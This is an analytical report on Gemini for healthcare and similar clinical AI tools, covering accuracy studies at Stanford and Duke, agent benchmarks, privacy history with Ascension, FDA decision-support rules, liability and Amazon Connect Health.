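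The number of active users would be even more useful if Google reported it for each skill, as a share of the staff with access. HCA's 81% adoption figure for the Commure scribe is a good example. But staff can use a tool without relying on its output. HCA has put an AI scheduling tool into 130 hospitals, and *HCA Healthcare’s strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence*, an article by Schlosser, credits such a tool in its abstract with cutting scheduling to two or three hours per cycle. In the KFF interview, Schlosser called HCA's scheduling tool "a little bit of a cautionary tale", because managers kept editing its schedules to look more like their own and lost some of the time it was meant to save. Google could also publish how often staff keep Gemini's drafts without major changes.

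Renewals are probably the best sign that customers value the product, because by then a hospital has seen the errors and the bills. For customers who pay by use and may have no renewal date, steady or rising use a year after they start would be almost as good a sign. Schlosser said HCA measures each tool's benefits as it expands and stops if they do not appear, so expanding Gemini for healthcare from a few hospitals to 100 would be much stronger evidence that HCA values it than agreeing to be named at the launch.

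## Tests of AI that reads patient charts

As of early December 2026, nobody outside Google appears to have published a test of Gemini for healthcare. The next best evidence comes from other software that does the same work. Stanford and Duke have each built a chart-reading tool and reported how it performs on real patients' charts, and several research teams have tested AI agents in simulated record systems. These systems use different models and search methods from Google's, so their error rates are only a rough guide to what a Gemini customer might see.

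### ChatEHR at Stanford

ChatEHR is a chat window inside Stanford Medicine's EHR. A doctor chooses which types of record and which dates to include, then asks a question in ordinary language. ChatEHR loads everything the doctor selected into the model, in several pieces if necessary, so it should miss fewer documents than Gemini, which probably searches a long chart for the relevant parts.

Stanford opened the tool to about 7,000 clinicians in September 2025. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,075 trained users ran more than 23,000 sessions in the first three months. By July 2026, the tool had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page.

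To estimate the error rate, Shah and colleagues had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare 719 summaries from those first three months with the patients' records. The average summary contained 0.73 hallucinations, meaning statements with no support in the record, and 1.60 inaccuracies, which contradicted the record. Half of the summaries had two or more errors. A manual review of errors from an earlier pilot found that most were mistakes about the order of events, mixed-up numbers, actions credited to the wrong person, or wrong guesses about the purpose of care, such as mistaking a lung investigation for a heart investigation.

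The true number of errors per summary is probably lower than the reported figure of more than two. For each part of a summary, the judging model received only the 200 or so passages that search software ranked most similar. If the supporting passage was not among them, a correct statement could count as a hallucination. The paper also doesn't give the length of the summaries, and two errors in 10 statements would be much worse than two in 60.

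Performance also varied a lot by task. In 2024 pilots of Stanford's software, two-thirds of the summaries it wrote for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only an eighth of its shift summaries for nurses were. The models have improved since then, but a hospital that has tested Gemini's chart preparation skill still knows little about how well the agent drafts appeals.

Shah and colleagues estimated that ChatEHR saved $6 million in its first year. They put the chat window's potential share at about $2.2 million a year, assuming that 100 people a day each ask three questions, that a physician's hour is worth $120, and that each answer saves 10 minutes, which they didn't measure.

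Other benefits come from seven automations, which run a fixed task on many charts. One of them looks for patients who could move to a unit for less serious cases. It spares case managers from reviewing about 120 charts a day, which is worth roughly $100,000 a year in labour, and the freed beds bring in at least $2.4 million in extra revenue. Insurers and patients pay that revenue, so it is a gain for Stanford but not a saving for the health system as a whole. The labour saving is uncertain because the saved minutes often come in periods too short for other work.

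Stanford School of Medicine is one of Google's launch customers, so it seems well placed to run Gemini and ChatEHR on the same charts and publish the results.

### Duke's randomised trial

Duke's tool, Scout, is closer to Gemini in design. An agent plans a search, sends sub-agents to look through notes, lab results and medicines, and writes an answer with a citation for each claim. Clicking a citation opens the source passage.

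Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026) tested Scout in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*. Twenty clinicians and other staff from seven specialties each completed 10 cases, such as filling in a patient's details for a meeting of cancer specialists. They did five with Scout and five with the EHR alone, in random order. The average time per case was 9.67 minutes with the EHR alone and 6.03 minutes with Scout, a reduction of 37.6% (95% confidence interval about 31% to 44%). These times include the wait for Scout's answers and some checking, since the researchers told participants to verify their work.

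Senior physicians then scored the finished work from 0 to 10 without knowing who had used Scout. The table shows the average difference.

| Quality measure | Difference with Scout (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +0.84 | 0.44 to 1.24 |
| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to 0.61 |
| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to 0.43 |

The completeness result is the most interesting because omissions are hard to spot in an AI summary. Clinicians also miss things when they search a chart by hand, and they seem to have missed more in this trial.

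The trial has clear weaknesses. Scout's developers ran it at their own hospital. Each specialty had one grader, who had also written the task and chosen the charts. Most specialties had only two participants. The trial had about 100 Scout cases, so a dangerous error that occurs once in 300 summaries would probably not have appeared.

The study also compared people who had the tool with people who didn't. That is the right comparison for a hospital whose staff check the output, but it doesn't show whether an unchecked AI summary is as good as a physician's.

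Gao and colleagues separately had an AI judge examine 70 of Scout's outputs, using the prompts from Stanford's evaluation. The judge flagged 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies. It found neither in two-thirds of the outputs and rated none of the errors as likely to cause even moderate harm.

The researchers then checked all 187 claims in five of the outputs by hand. The AI judge had flagged 17 of the claims, but 11 of those were correct and well supported, and two more were correct but poorly cited. The other four, about 2% of all the claims, were wrong. The reviewers found nothing that Scout had invented outright. Each output contained about 37 claims, so a 2% error rate means nearly one wrong claim per patient, but five outputs are too few to give a reliable rate.

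The time saving also casts doubt on Stanford's estimate, which assumes that ChatEHR saves 10 minutes per question. If it saved 3.6 minutes, the chat window would be worth about $800,000 a year. In a Duke survey of 100 early users, respondents reported saving 5 to 15 minutes per patient, which fits Stanford's assumption better, but I trust the timed trial more.

Duke opened Scout to 8,306 clinicians' accounts on 9 July 2026. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks over 11 months, including the earlier limited release. About 60% of new users came back the following month, and 46% of those followed for long enough were active in the sixth month. Clinicians evidently find Scout useful, but the study did not reassess its accuracy or examine patient outcomes.

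### Agents in simulated record systems

A benchmark can test an agent on tasks that would be too risky to try on real patients. Researchers load patient records into a test server with a FHIR interface, give the agent a task, and check its answer and any orders it places.

Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025) built *MedAgentBench*, an early test with 300 tasks and 100 patient profiles based on real Stanford records. Most tasks took only a few steps, such as finding the latest magnesium result or ordering potassium if the level was low. The best model in January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of all the tasks. It got 85% of the lookups right but only 54% of the tasks that changed the record.

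Those scores are nearly two years old, and they partly measured formatting. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 18%, while the older Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 62%, and weaker medical knowledge is unlikely to explain so large a gap. *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (2026) found that an undocumented rule had caused systematic failures on two types of task in the original benchmark. The test server accepted the word "oral" as plain text but rejected the same information as a coded entry.

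The same paper tested six models on a later version with 508 tasks. On the 30 tasks that involved recording a blood pressure reading, three models passed all of them and two passed none. These results probably reflect data formats more than medical judgement. The researchers also wrote a simple program with the right clinical decision for each type of task built in. It passed only 354 of 401 training tasks (88%), so a model with a similar score may be making few medical mistakes.

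*Medmarks* (2026) describes another change, in which MedAgentBench v2 gave the agent tools for arithmetic and formatting, plus a memory that adds an instruction after each failure. The scores are harder to compare with the original ones because the agent can learn the test's quirks. But a hospital would do much the same when it corrects a skill after a bad summary.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on longer, harder tasks based on 100 real cases in which a family doctor had asked a specialist for advice. The agent has to search the chart, interpret the findings, place orders and write a note, which takes 27 tool calls on average. Physicians reviewed every task. The results below, from May 2026, are for five of the 12 models tested.

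| Model | Tasks completed in one attempt | Tasks completed in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 3% |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then, so 46% is not the current limit. The scoring is also strict, because the agent must pass every checkpoint in a task and the average task has 6.7. If failures were independent, a model that passed 89% of checkpoints would complete about 46% of tasks (0.89^6.7).

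Gemini scored only 6%, but the test used simple agent software without Google's skills or connectors. The test also required the agent to prescribe drugs and order tests, which Gemini for healthcare cannot do in a hospital's EHR. Of GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints, only 10% involved finding data, while 42.5% involved clinical reasoning. Finding data accounted for about 15% of Gemini's failed checkpoints, and Gemini failed far more often overall. Google's customers can also choose models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a hospital has good reason to test several before settling on one.

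Some of the failures are directly relevant to chart summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 said a patient was not taking a stomach-acid drug, but the chart listed one, pantoprazole. GPT-5.5 was better at reporting what the record contained, and it made about 42 tool calls per task, compared with 25 for Opus 4.6. More searching seems to help, though it would cost more under usage pricing.

Outright wrong conclusions were rare for both models. More often, the agent's answer was broadly right but left out a dose, a plan for follow-up tests or a safety warning.

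A hospital's own systems are messier than simulated servers. *EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo that connected GPT-4.1 to the record database through MCP, the standard that Google's partners use for their connectors. The model consistently chose and ran the right tools on six infection-control tasks. The test covered only eight patients, so it mainly shows that the connection can work.

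### Correct citations and wrong summaries

A citation doesn't guarantee that a claim is right, and Duke's experience includes several ways for a cited summary to go wrong.

Some of the errors found in the manual review occurred because Scout relied on a document that a more recent one contradicted. A nurse who clicked on such a citation would find a real note that matched the summary. To catch the error, she would have to notice the date and look for a newer document.

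In other cases the model misreads the source. In April 2026, Duke clinicians evaluating discharge summaries found that the model occasionally misunderstood how doses were described and added them up incorrectly. For example, a note might read "apixaban 10 mg daily, 5 mg morning and 5 mg evening", and a model that adds all three numbers would report 20 mg a day. According to Yeh and colleagues, the real errors looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot them. Duke caught the problem before clinical use, and no affected summary entered a patient's chart. It told the model to copy medication details word for word and never calculate doses.

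The citation system can also fail. Duke's engineers found in May that a sub-agent could fail partway through a search, after it had begun to return evidence. Scout checked for evidence only once, when the sub-agent's turn ended, so it could in principle have written an answer with no evidence to support it. The engineers moved the check to just before the final answer. Gemini can also pass work to sub-agents, so a hospital should ask Google what happens when one fails.

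Text in a retrieved document can mislead an agent, whether someone planted it there or a doctor copied an outdated diagnosis from an earlier note.

Omissions are even harder to measure, and the usual method misses them. The AI judges at Stanford and Duke split a summary into claims and looked for support for each one. A summary that said only "The patient has high blood pressure" would get a perfect score if that were true, even if the patient also had cancer. To count omissions, someone has to know what the summary should have contained. Duke's trial used graders who already knew the charts, which is slow and expensive.

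Cost can cause omissions too. At Duke, a Scout task that searched a patient's whole history had a median cost of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for one that covered the past 30 days. Duke therefore replaced the "all time" option with a two-year window, though users can still enter earlier dates by hand. This is reasonable for most questions, but the window would miss a bad reaction to an anaesthetic four years ago unless a newer document mentioned it. Google's customers who pay by use will also be tempted to search less.

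### Whether clinicians check

Google relies on human reviewers to catch these mistakes, so it matters how often they open the sources. Neither Stanford nor Duke appears to have reported this, although both keep detailed logs.

Shah and colleagues warn that users may check AI-generated text less as they get used to it, and recommend tracking how often users open source documents. At the time of the paper, automatic citations were still a planned feature of ChatEHR, so a doctor who wanted to verify a summary had to go back through the chart.

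Duke's trial is weak evidence that new users don't trust the software blindly. Participants rated their own performance 4.8 points worse on a 100-point scale when they used Scout, even though blinded graders found the work at least as good. Gao and colleagues suggest that people are more confident in information they found themselves. But these participants were new to the tool, knew they were in a study and had been told to verify its output. A nurse who has read 500 summaries without finding a serious mistake may well stop opening the citations.

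Error reports from users can't fill the gap. Only about 5% of ChatEHR users gave feedback on its answers, and a third of that feedback was negative. At Duke, users rated 4.2% of Scout's early responses, and 39 of the 277 ratings were the lowest possible. People may be more likely to rate an answer when something is wrong with it. They also don't report errors they don't notice, as at HCA.

Testing a reusable prompt or skill before staff use it may work better than relying on them to check each result. Duke's users have saved 752 prompts for repeated use, and Duke had approved only two of them for the whole health system by August 2026. Duke requires a prompt shared by up to five people to succeed in more than 85% of at least five test cases. This is a weak test, because a prompt that works only 70% of the time would pass all five cases about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). For prompts shared by up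 to about 20 people, Duke requires at least 30 test runs, which is much more convincing. Hospitals that write their own Gemini skills will need a similar rule.

### A thousand summaries a day

If a hospital produced 1,000 AI summaries a day, 500 would contain two or more errors at Stanford's rate, according to the AI judge. At Duke's rate, about 330 would contain at least one. If reviewers fully corrected a share c of these faulty summaries, 500 × (1 − c) would remain at Stanford's rate and about 330 × (1 − c) at Duke's.

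| Share of faulty summaries that reviewers fully correct | Left at Stanford's rate | Left at Duke's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 330 |
| 50% | 250 | 165 |
| 80% | 100 | 66 |
| 95% | 25 | 17 |

If a reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each error, she will catch both errors in a summary that contains two only 64% of the time. At Stanford's rate, at least 180 of the 500 summaries would still contain an error after her review.

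These figures are probably too high, because AI judges raise false alarms. At Stanford's average of 2.33 flagged errors per summary, 1,000 summaries a day would produce 2,330 flags. In Duke's manual check, only four of 17 flags were factual errors. If the same proportion of Stanford's flags were factual errors, the hospital would have about 550 a day, and reviewers who caught 80% would miss about 110. The real number could easily be half or twice this estimate, because the two hospitals used different judging models and 17 flags are a tiny sample.

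Most of those errors would do no harm, such as crediting the wrong doctor with ordering a blood test, but a summary that gives the wrong dose of a blood thinner could kill someone. None of these studies had enough cases to estimate well how many of the remaining errors would change a patient's treatment, which is the number that matters most. The counts also exclude information that the summaries left out.

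A hospital trying Gemini could get much better figures for its own patients by having physicians compare 100 randomly chosen summaries with the full charts. The physicians would note omissions and wrong statements, and mark any that would have affected care. At half an hour per chart, the review would take 50 hours of physicians' time and cost about $6,000 at the hourly rate Stanford used. It would estimate the share of faulty summaries to within about 10 percentage points, but could still miss a rare and dangerous error.

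## Privacy and medical-device rules: from Google's Ascension project to Gemini for healthcare

Google had earlier tried to bring together scattered patient records at Ascension, a Catholic health system with about 2,600 hospitals, doctors' offices and other sites. Google's search tool showed doctors a patient's records from several EHRs in one place, much as Gemini's chart skills do now. Ascension moved identifiable records to Google's cloud for this work without asking the patients, and most people first heard of it in November 2019.

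### Project Nightingale

The Wall Street Journal reported on 11 November 2019 that Google's work with Ascension, code-named Project Nightingale, gave the company patients' names, birth dates, diagnoses, lab results and hospital histories. About 150 Google employees had access, and the newspaper wrote that nobody had notified patients or doctors. Harvard Business Review's *Why Google’s Move into Patient Information Is a Big Deal* (2019) put the number of patients at 50 million, though Ascension was testing the project's search tool at only a few sites.

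Google denied that the project was secret. In *Our partnership with Ascension*, Shaukat (2019) pointed to a July 2019 earnings call in which Google named Ascension as a customer, and to briefings for Ascension's clinical leaders. But the remark on the call was a single sentence about AI improving "the healthcare experience and outcomes", from which patients could not have learned that Google was storing their lab results.

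An anonymous whistleblower who had worked on the project objected in the Guardian that patients could not opt out. Leaders of a House committee asked for answers, according to The HIPAA Journal's *House Committee Leaders Request Answers from Google and Ascension on Project Nightingale*. Senators Bill Cassidy, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal also sent Google a list of questions.

In its reply, Google (2019) told the senators that it had signed a BAA with Ascension in August 2018 and used the records only to provide services to Ascension. It said it did not use them for advertising, combine them with its consumer data, build them into the models behind the search tool or pay Ascension for them. When asked how many patients' records it had received and what they contained, Google referred the senators to Ascension. The senators considered the reply incomplete and turned to Ascension,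 according to The HIPAA Journal.

Google told the senators that it let employees see identifiable records because medical data is so complex and poorly standardised that they had to configure and tune the software on real charts. Gemini's connectors will have to handle the same kind of data, with its local codes and odd filing habits. It is unclear whether Google's engineers will see identifiable charts while setting up Gemini for healthcare. Consultants who build custom workflows for a hospital may also need to see them, in which case they too would have to be covered by a BAA.

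The Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA for the federal health department, opened an inquiry within days. Its director said the office wanted to learn more about "this mass collection of individuals' medical records", according to The Hill's *Federal inquiry opened into Google health data deal*. The office does not appear to have published a finding. Feathers (2021), in *Project Nightingale investigation documents*, requested the inquiry's papers under the Freedom of Information Act, and the request's last recorded status is "In Process". The office may have found nothing wrong, settled the matter informally or let it lapse, so the lack of a penalty is only weak evidence that Google and Ascension followed the rules.

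### Sharing records without asking patients

The basic arrangement was probably lawful. Ascension listed three conditions, none of them the patient's permission, under which HIPAA lets a hospital share identifiable records with another organisation: the two have a BAA, the data supports care, payment or the hospital's operations, and the hospital shares only the minimum needed for the task. In the American Medical Association article *Google-Ascension deal comes as concerns rise on use of health data*, O'Reilly described the BAA as a long-standing and legal way to share data.

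Hospitals could hardly work otherwise, since they use outside companies for billing, data storage and much else. Google argued that if patients could opt out, doctors would have to look for records in different systems, which could endanger patients. This is a good argument for storing all patients' records in one system, but a much weaker one for letting engineers use them to tune a product still in early testing, because Ascension could have started with patients who had agreed to take part.

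The same rules apply to Gemini for healthcare, so Northwell does not have to ask patients before the agent reads their charts. The third condition may be the hardest to apply to an agent. A benefits check needs the plan booklet and the deductible balance, but not a psychiatrist's notes. A summary before surgery might need almost anything in the chart, and HIPAA largely exempts disclosures to providers for treatment from the minimum-data rule. A hospital should therefore limit the agent's access by task as well as by user, so that the agent does not search a whole chart to answer an insurance question, even for a nurse who may open all of it.

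*Healthcare in the AI Crosshairs* (2019), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that a BAA can also let a hospital's contractor strip the identifying details from patient records. HIPAA no longer applies to the de-identified records, and the contractor can use them for its own purposes unless the contract forbids it.

### Dinerstein v. Google

Google had already received records of that kind from the University of Chicago for research into predicting readmissions and other medical events. Judge Pallmeyer's 2020 federal court ruling in *Dinerstein v. Google and University of Chicago* described the data as "de-identified" records of all adult patients treated at the university's hospital from January 2010 through June 2016.

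Matt Dinerstein, who had been an inpatient in June 2015, sued Google and the university on behalf of himself and other patients. HIPAA does not let patients sue over violations, so he brought state-law claims, including breach of contract, consumer fraud and invasion of privacy. He worried mainly that Google could use the large amount it knew about people from its other services to work out whose records these were.

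Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer dismissed the case. In July 2023, the Seventh Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason, according to Midpage's *Matt Dinerstein v. Google LLC*. The court held that Dinerstein lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court, because he had not plausibly alleged a concrete injury.

Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023) called the decision a major win for privacy compliance officers. The defendants won on standing, which does not settle whether the university had removed enough identifying detail or kept its promises to patients. Federal judges in New York and Washington, D.C. have since rejected the court's approach to standing in contract cases, according to a column by Garmisa in the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin.

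The decision would protect Google less in a dispute over Gemini for healthcare. The agent works with charts that include patients' names, so a patient whose diagnosis leaked would find it much easier to show an injury than Dinerstein did.

### Contractual promises and technical controls

Google's privacy commitments for Gemini are partly contractual promises and partly software features. A hospital usually cannot see whether Google is keeping the contractual promises, so it depends on outside audits and the threat of a lawsuit. The hospital can test the software controls itself, but a careless administrator can misconfigure them.

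| Protection | Type | What a hospital should check |
|---|---|---|
| No training on customer data | Contractual | Who at the hospital can give Google permission to train |
| Limits on other uses of patient data | Contractual, in the BAA | Whether Google may de-identify records and keep the result |
| Users' existing permissions apply | Technical | Whether those permissions are already too broad |
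| Audit logs | Technical | Whether they record what the agent opened, and for whom |
| Customer control over connected data | Mostly technical | Who can add a data source or change the settings |

Google's contract restricts training on customer data more broadly than its publicity, which mentions only foundation models. Under the terms described in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google may not use a customer's data to train or fine-tune any AI model, including models in preview, without the customer's permission or instruction. But the customer is the hospital or insurer, so patients have no say if it agrees to training, although HIPAA would still limit what it could allow.

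The evidence for the technical controls is thinner. *Commonly-asked questions on Gemini security and compliance*, a guide from the Google reseller Digicloud Africa, explains that Gemini Enterprise checks both whether a person may use the application and which connected data that person may see. *Humans will do high-touch, empathetic, clinical judgment-type work*, TechRadar's interview with Google's Aashima Gupta, lists auditability and role-based access among the keys to making AI succeed in healthcare. At Ascension, Google logged access by its own staff. A hospital using Gemini also needs a log of the agent's searches, because the agent may open 40 documents to answer a nurse's question without her seeing them. It is unclear how detailed Gemini's logs are.

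Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* also restrict what customers can do during the preview. Customers may use such products only for evaluation and testing, and may not disclose the output to a third party, unless Google permits it in writing. Read literally, this would stop a hospital from sending an insurer an appeal that Gemini had drafted. Google may well have given the launch customers permission in their order forms, but this is unclear. In 2023, Google Cloud went further and barred customers from using its health AI previews in clinical practice.

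A hospital can also become subject to Google's terms through another vendor. Altera, which makes Northwell's Sunrise EHR, offers note-taking software that sends patient data to Gemini. Altera (2025) requires its clients to accept Google's BAA for that data and warns that Google's agreement may divide the risk differently from their BAA with Altera.

### Choosing an Anthropic or OpenAI model

When the agent sends a question to a model, it has to include the relevant parts of the chart. A prompt about the woman with the painful knee might contain her name, her medication list and the cardiologist's note. If a hospital chooses another company's model, it needs to know who keeps that prompt and for how long.

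Google turns off prompt logging for other companies' models by default, according to Google Cloud's *Security controls*. But Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* lists an exception for two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose prompts and responses are retained for up to 30 days. It is unclear whether this exception covers the newer 5.2 versions. Anthropic's commercial terms also govern the use of its models on Google's platform, but it is unclear which terms apply to OpenAI's models.

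The 30-day rule could cover some of the most sensitive prompts, because Gemini for healthcare sends complex clinical work to stronger models. Still, thirty days is not long, and there are good reasons to keep prompts for a while, such as detecting misuse. Before switching models, a hospital should get written confirmation that its BAA with Google covers the new one, or sign a separate BAA with the company that made it. In 2019, Google told the senators that it signs such agreements with any subcontractor that needs access to patient data.

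### When software counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016, Congress excluded certain software that supports clinical decisions from this regulation, and the FDA has since published guidance on which software qualifies for the exclusion. Critics thought the 2022 version was too strict. They included the chairman of the Senate health committee, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The chairman, Cassidy, was one of the senators who had questioned Google about Ascension.

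The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding, decision-support software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or monitor.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, lab results or clinical guidelines.
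3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

The fourth criterion matters most for a language model, because nobody can follow the model's internal calculations. The FDA does not require clinicians to follow them, but it recommends telling clinicians in plain language how the developer built and tested the software, what data the developer used and what information is missing for the patient in question. The agency also considers automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, since the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the basis for its suggestion.

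Google does not appear to have announced how it classifies each of Gemini's skills.

#### Summarising a chart

An ordinary chart summary is probably not a medical device. The FDA's examples of functions that can qualify for the exclusion include patient summaries, comparisons of medication lists, and alerts about redundant test orders. Northwell's chief executive wants something close to the last of these for repeat CT scans.

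The agent can also summarise a radiologist's written report, but it would fail the first criterion if it analysed the scan itself. Analysing repeated measurements can fail the criterion too. The FDA treats software as a device if it uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings from the EHR to warn that a patient is getting worse. A hospital could therefore turn a summary tool into a device by writing a custom skill that adds such a warning.

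Gemini's links to its sources help a lot with the fourth criterion, unless a summary leaves out records the agent could not open, without a note that they are missing.

#### Checking insurance benefits

A benefits check is almost certainly not a medical device. Working out that a patient owes $500 for an MRI does not diagnose or treat anything, and the 2016 law separately excludes administrative software for healthcare facilities. An insurer that uses the agent to review whether care is medically necessary has more reason to worry about state laws on automated denials.

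#### Suggesting treatment from a guideline

Treatment suggestions come closest to being regulated as a medical device. Suppose an oncologist asks about a patient with stage III colon cancer, and the agent lists the treatments in the current guideline. This should be exempt from the device rules if she can see the guideline and its date, the facts the agent took from the chart, and how they match the guideline's criteria. The agent should also tell her if it could not find important information, such as the patient's kidney function.

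It might not qualify if Gemini simply passed on an answer from a partner's agent. In one of the FDA's examples, software ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. The software counts as a device because the clinician cannot read the full studies or see which ones best match her patient.

The 2026 guidance is less strict about single recommendations. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The recommendation must go to a health care professional, such as a licensed nurse, and not to a patient or a scheduling clerk without a clinical licence or certificate.

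If Gemini's chart skills are not devices, Google does not need FDA clearance to sell them, and the FDA will not check their accuracy beforehand, so hospitals will have to do most of the testing themselves. Skipping FDA review seems reasonable for a tool that finds old lab results. But the fourth criterion concerns whether the software is intended to let clinicians check its sources, not whether they actually do.

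### Liability for a wrong summary

Suppose the summary for the knee operation leaves out apixaban, the surgeon operates, and the woman bleeds badly. She would most likely sue the surgeon and the hospital for malpractice, which usually falls under state law. She would have to prove that they did not take reasonable professional care and that this caused the harm.

Saying that the software missed the blood thinner would be a poor defence for the surgeon, because surgeons routinely ask patients about blood thinners before an operation, whether or not they use AI. Google also sells the agent on the understanding that a clinician reviews its work and makes the decisions. The defence would be even weaker if the summary gave the wrong dose but linked to a note with the right one.

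Cases where an AI summary omits something from a very long chart are harder to judge. Doctors have always relied on summaries by colleagues, and nobody expects a surgeon to read 300 pages before every operation. As more hospitals use AI summaries, courts may accept that relying on one for minor details is reasonable, and they could eventually decide that ignoring one is careless.

The hospital is usually responsible for its employees' negligence, and could also be at fault itself. If its own tests had shown that the agent often missed medicines from outside records, and the hospital neither fixed the problem nor warned staff, the patient would have a strong argument.

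A claim against Google is much less predictable. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to apply product liability law to software, although a federal judge let such claims against a chatbot company proceed in 2025. Google would probably argue that the surgeon's decision, not the summary, caused the injury. It could also cite contract terms such as those in a government reseller agreement published by Carahsoft, which bars customers from using Google's services for "High Risk Activities". Google generally defines that term by the danger of death or serious injury, and it is debatable whether it covers reading a chart before surgery. Such clauses can stop a hospital from recovering its costs from Google, but they do not bind a patient who never signed them.

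American courts appear to have decided few, if any, cases about AI chart summaries. The law is fairly settled that clinicians remain responsible for their own decisions, but not on how a hospital and its software supplier should share the cost of a mistake. A good audit log would help in disputes over either question, because it could show whether the agent had found the cardiologist's note and whether anyone had opened it.

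## Amazon Connect Health

Amazon Connect Health is a set of AI agents that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, launched on 5 March 2026. Some of the agents answer patients' phone calls, and others help doctors with chart summaries, notes and billing codes. Google designed Gemini for healthcare for staff who need information from several systems, whereas Amazon started with patients who wait on hold when they phone to book an appointment.

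Amazon Connect Health grew mostly out of a product Amazon already sold. In March 2017, Amazon launched Amazon Connect, call-centre software that runs in its cloud, according to TechTarget's *AWS Unveils Amazon Connect Health*. By 2026, the software handled more than 16 million interactions a day for businesses of all kinds, including hospitals, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Connect Health*. AWS reported that JMC, a hospital in Florida, cut its call centre's operating expenses by 30% after switching to the software. On 26 November 2025, AWS previewed two healthcare agents inside Amazon Connect, one to verify callers and one to book appointments (AWS News, *Announcing agentic AI for healthcare patient engagement in Amazon Connect (Preview)*). It then added three agents for clinicians and launched all five as a separate product.

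### From five agents to eight

The table compares each agent's status in AWS's March launch notice, *Introducing Amazon Connect Health, Agentic AI Built for Healthcare* (2026), with its status in late November on AWS's product page, *Amazon Connect Health*.

| Agent | What it does | March 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient verification | Checks a caller's identity against the EHR | Generally available | Generally available |
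| Appointment management | Books, moves and cancels visits by phone | Preview | Generally available |
| Patient insights | Summarises the patient's history before a visit | Preview | Preview |
| Ambient documentation | Drafts a note from the conversation during a visit | Generally available | Generally available |
| Medical coding | Suggests diagnosis and billing codes | Preview | Preview |
| Prescription management | Takes refill and renewal requests by phone | Not offered | Generally available |
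| Password reset | Sends a link to reset a patient-portal password | Not offered | Generally available |
| Information assistance | Answers questions about parking, opening hours and so on | Not offered | Generally available |

AWS announced the last three on 17 November, a week after Google's launch. So the phone side of the product has moved quickly, but two of the three agents for clinicians are still in preview.

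A hospital can switch on the phone agents itself. The agents for clinicians come as a software kit for developers, so a doctor gets them only if her EHR vendor or her employer's programmers build them in. Veradigm, an EHR vendor, has built in the note-drafting agent, and another vendor, Greenway Health, plans to add scheduling, patient insights and medical coding.

Patient insights is the closest of the eight to Google's chart preparation skill. AWS's *Amazon Connect Health FAQs* puts manual chart review at 8 to 12 minutes per patient, which fits the average of 9.67 minutes per case in Duke's trial. The agent combines structured FHIR records with documents such as discharge summaries, and links every clinical statement to its source. In July it accepted at most 10 documents per summary. For a patient with 40 specialist letters, somebody has to choose which 10 to include, and could easily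 leave out a cardiologist's note about a blood thinner.

The agent also lists conditions from a patient's records in earlier years that raise payment under federal risk-adjustment rules, and prompts the clinician to confirm whether the patient still has them. This can correct omissions. But because the prompts cover diagnoses that increase payment, a hospital should check whether its doctors confirm them too readily.

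The ambient documentation agent is an ambient scribe that extends HealthScribe, which Amazon launched in 2023. A doctor can click on a statement in the draft note and hear the part of the visit it came from. Netsmart, an EHR vendor with more than 1,300 client organisations, told AWS that use of ambient documentation had risen by 275%, but neither company gave the starting level.

The medical coding agent gives each suggested code a confidence score and points to the lines of the note that support it. Its main focus so far is outpatient primary care. AWS blocks any output that contains anything other than codes and their modifiers, which will stop a garbled answer but not a wrong code. Naji Shafi, AWS's head of healthcare AI, told Healthcare Dive that a person has to approve both notes and codes.

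### A scheduling call

Suppose the woman with the painful knee phones the hospital at nine in the evening to book an appointment with her surgeon after work next week. The agent must first verify her identity. AWS's *Agent customization* lists three steps: a phone number or medical record number, then a date of birth, then a zip code or the last four digits of a Social Security number. The agent looks for a matching patient in the EHR. An ex-husband would probably know her phone number, birth date and zip code, so the Social Security digits are safer, though some callers won't want to give them to a machine.

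The agent can then check her insurance while she is on the line. This optional check requires the hospital to supply a small program that queries the insurer. A hospital could also tell the agent to book an expensive service only if the insurer has approved the prior authorization request, Shafi told Healthcare Dive. That would keep her from taking an MRI slot for a scan the insurer hasn't yet approved.

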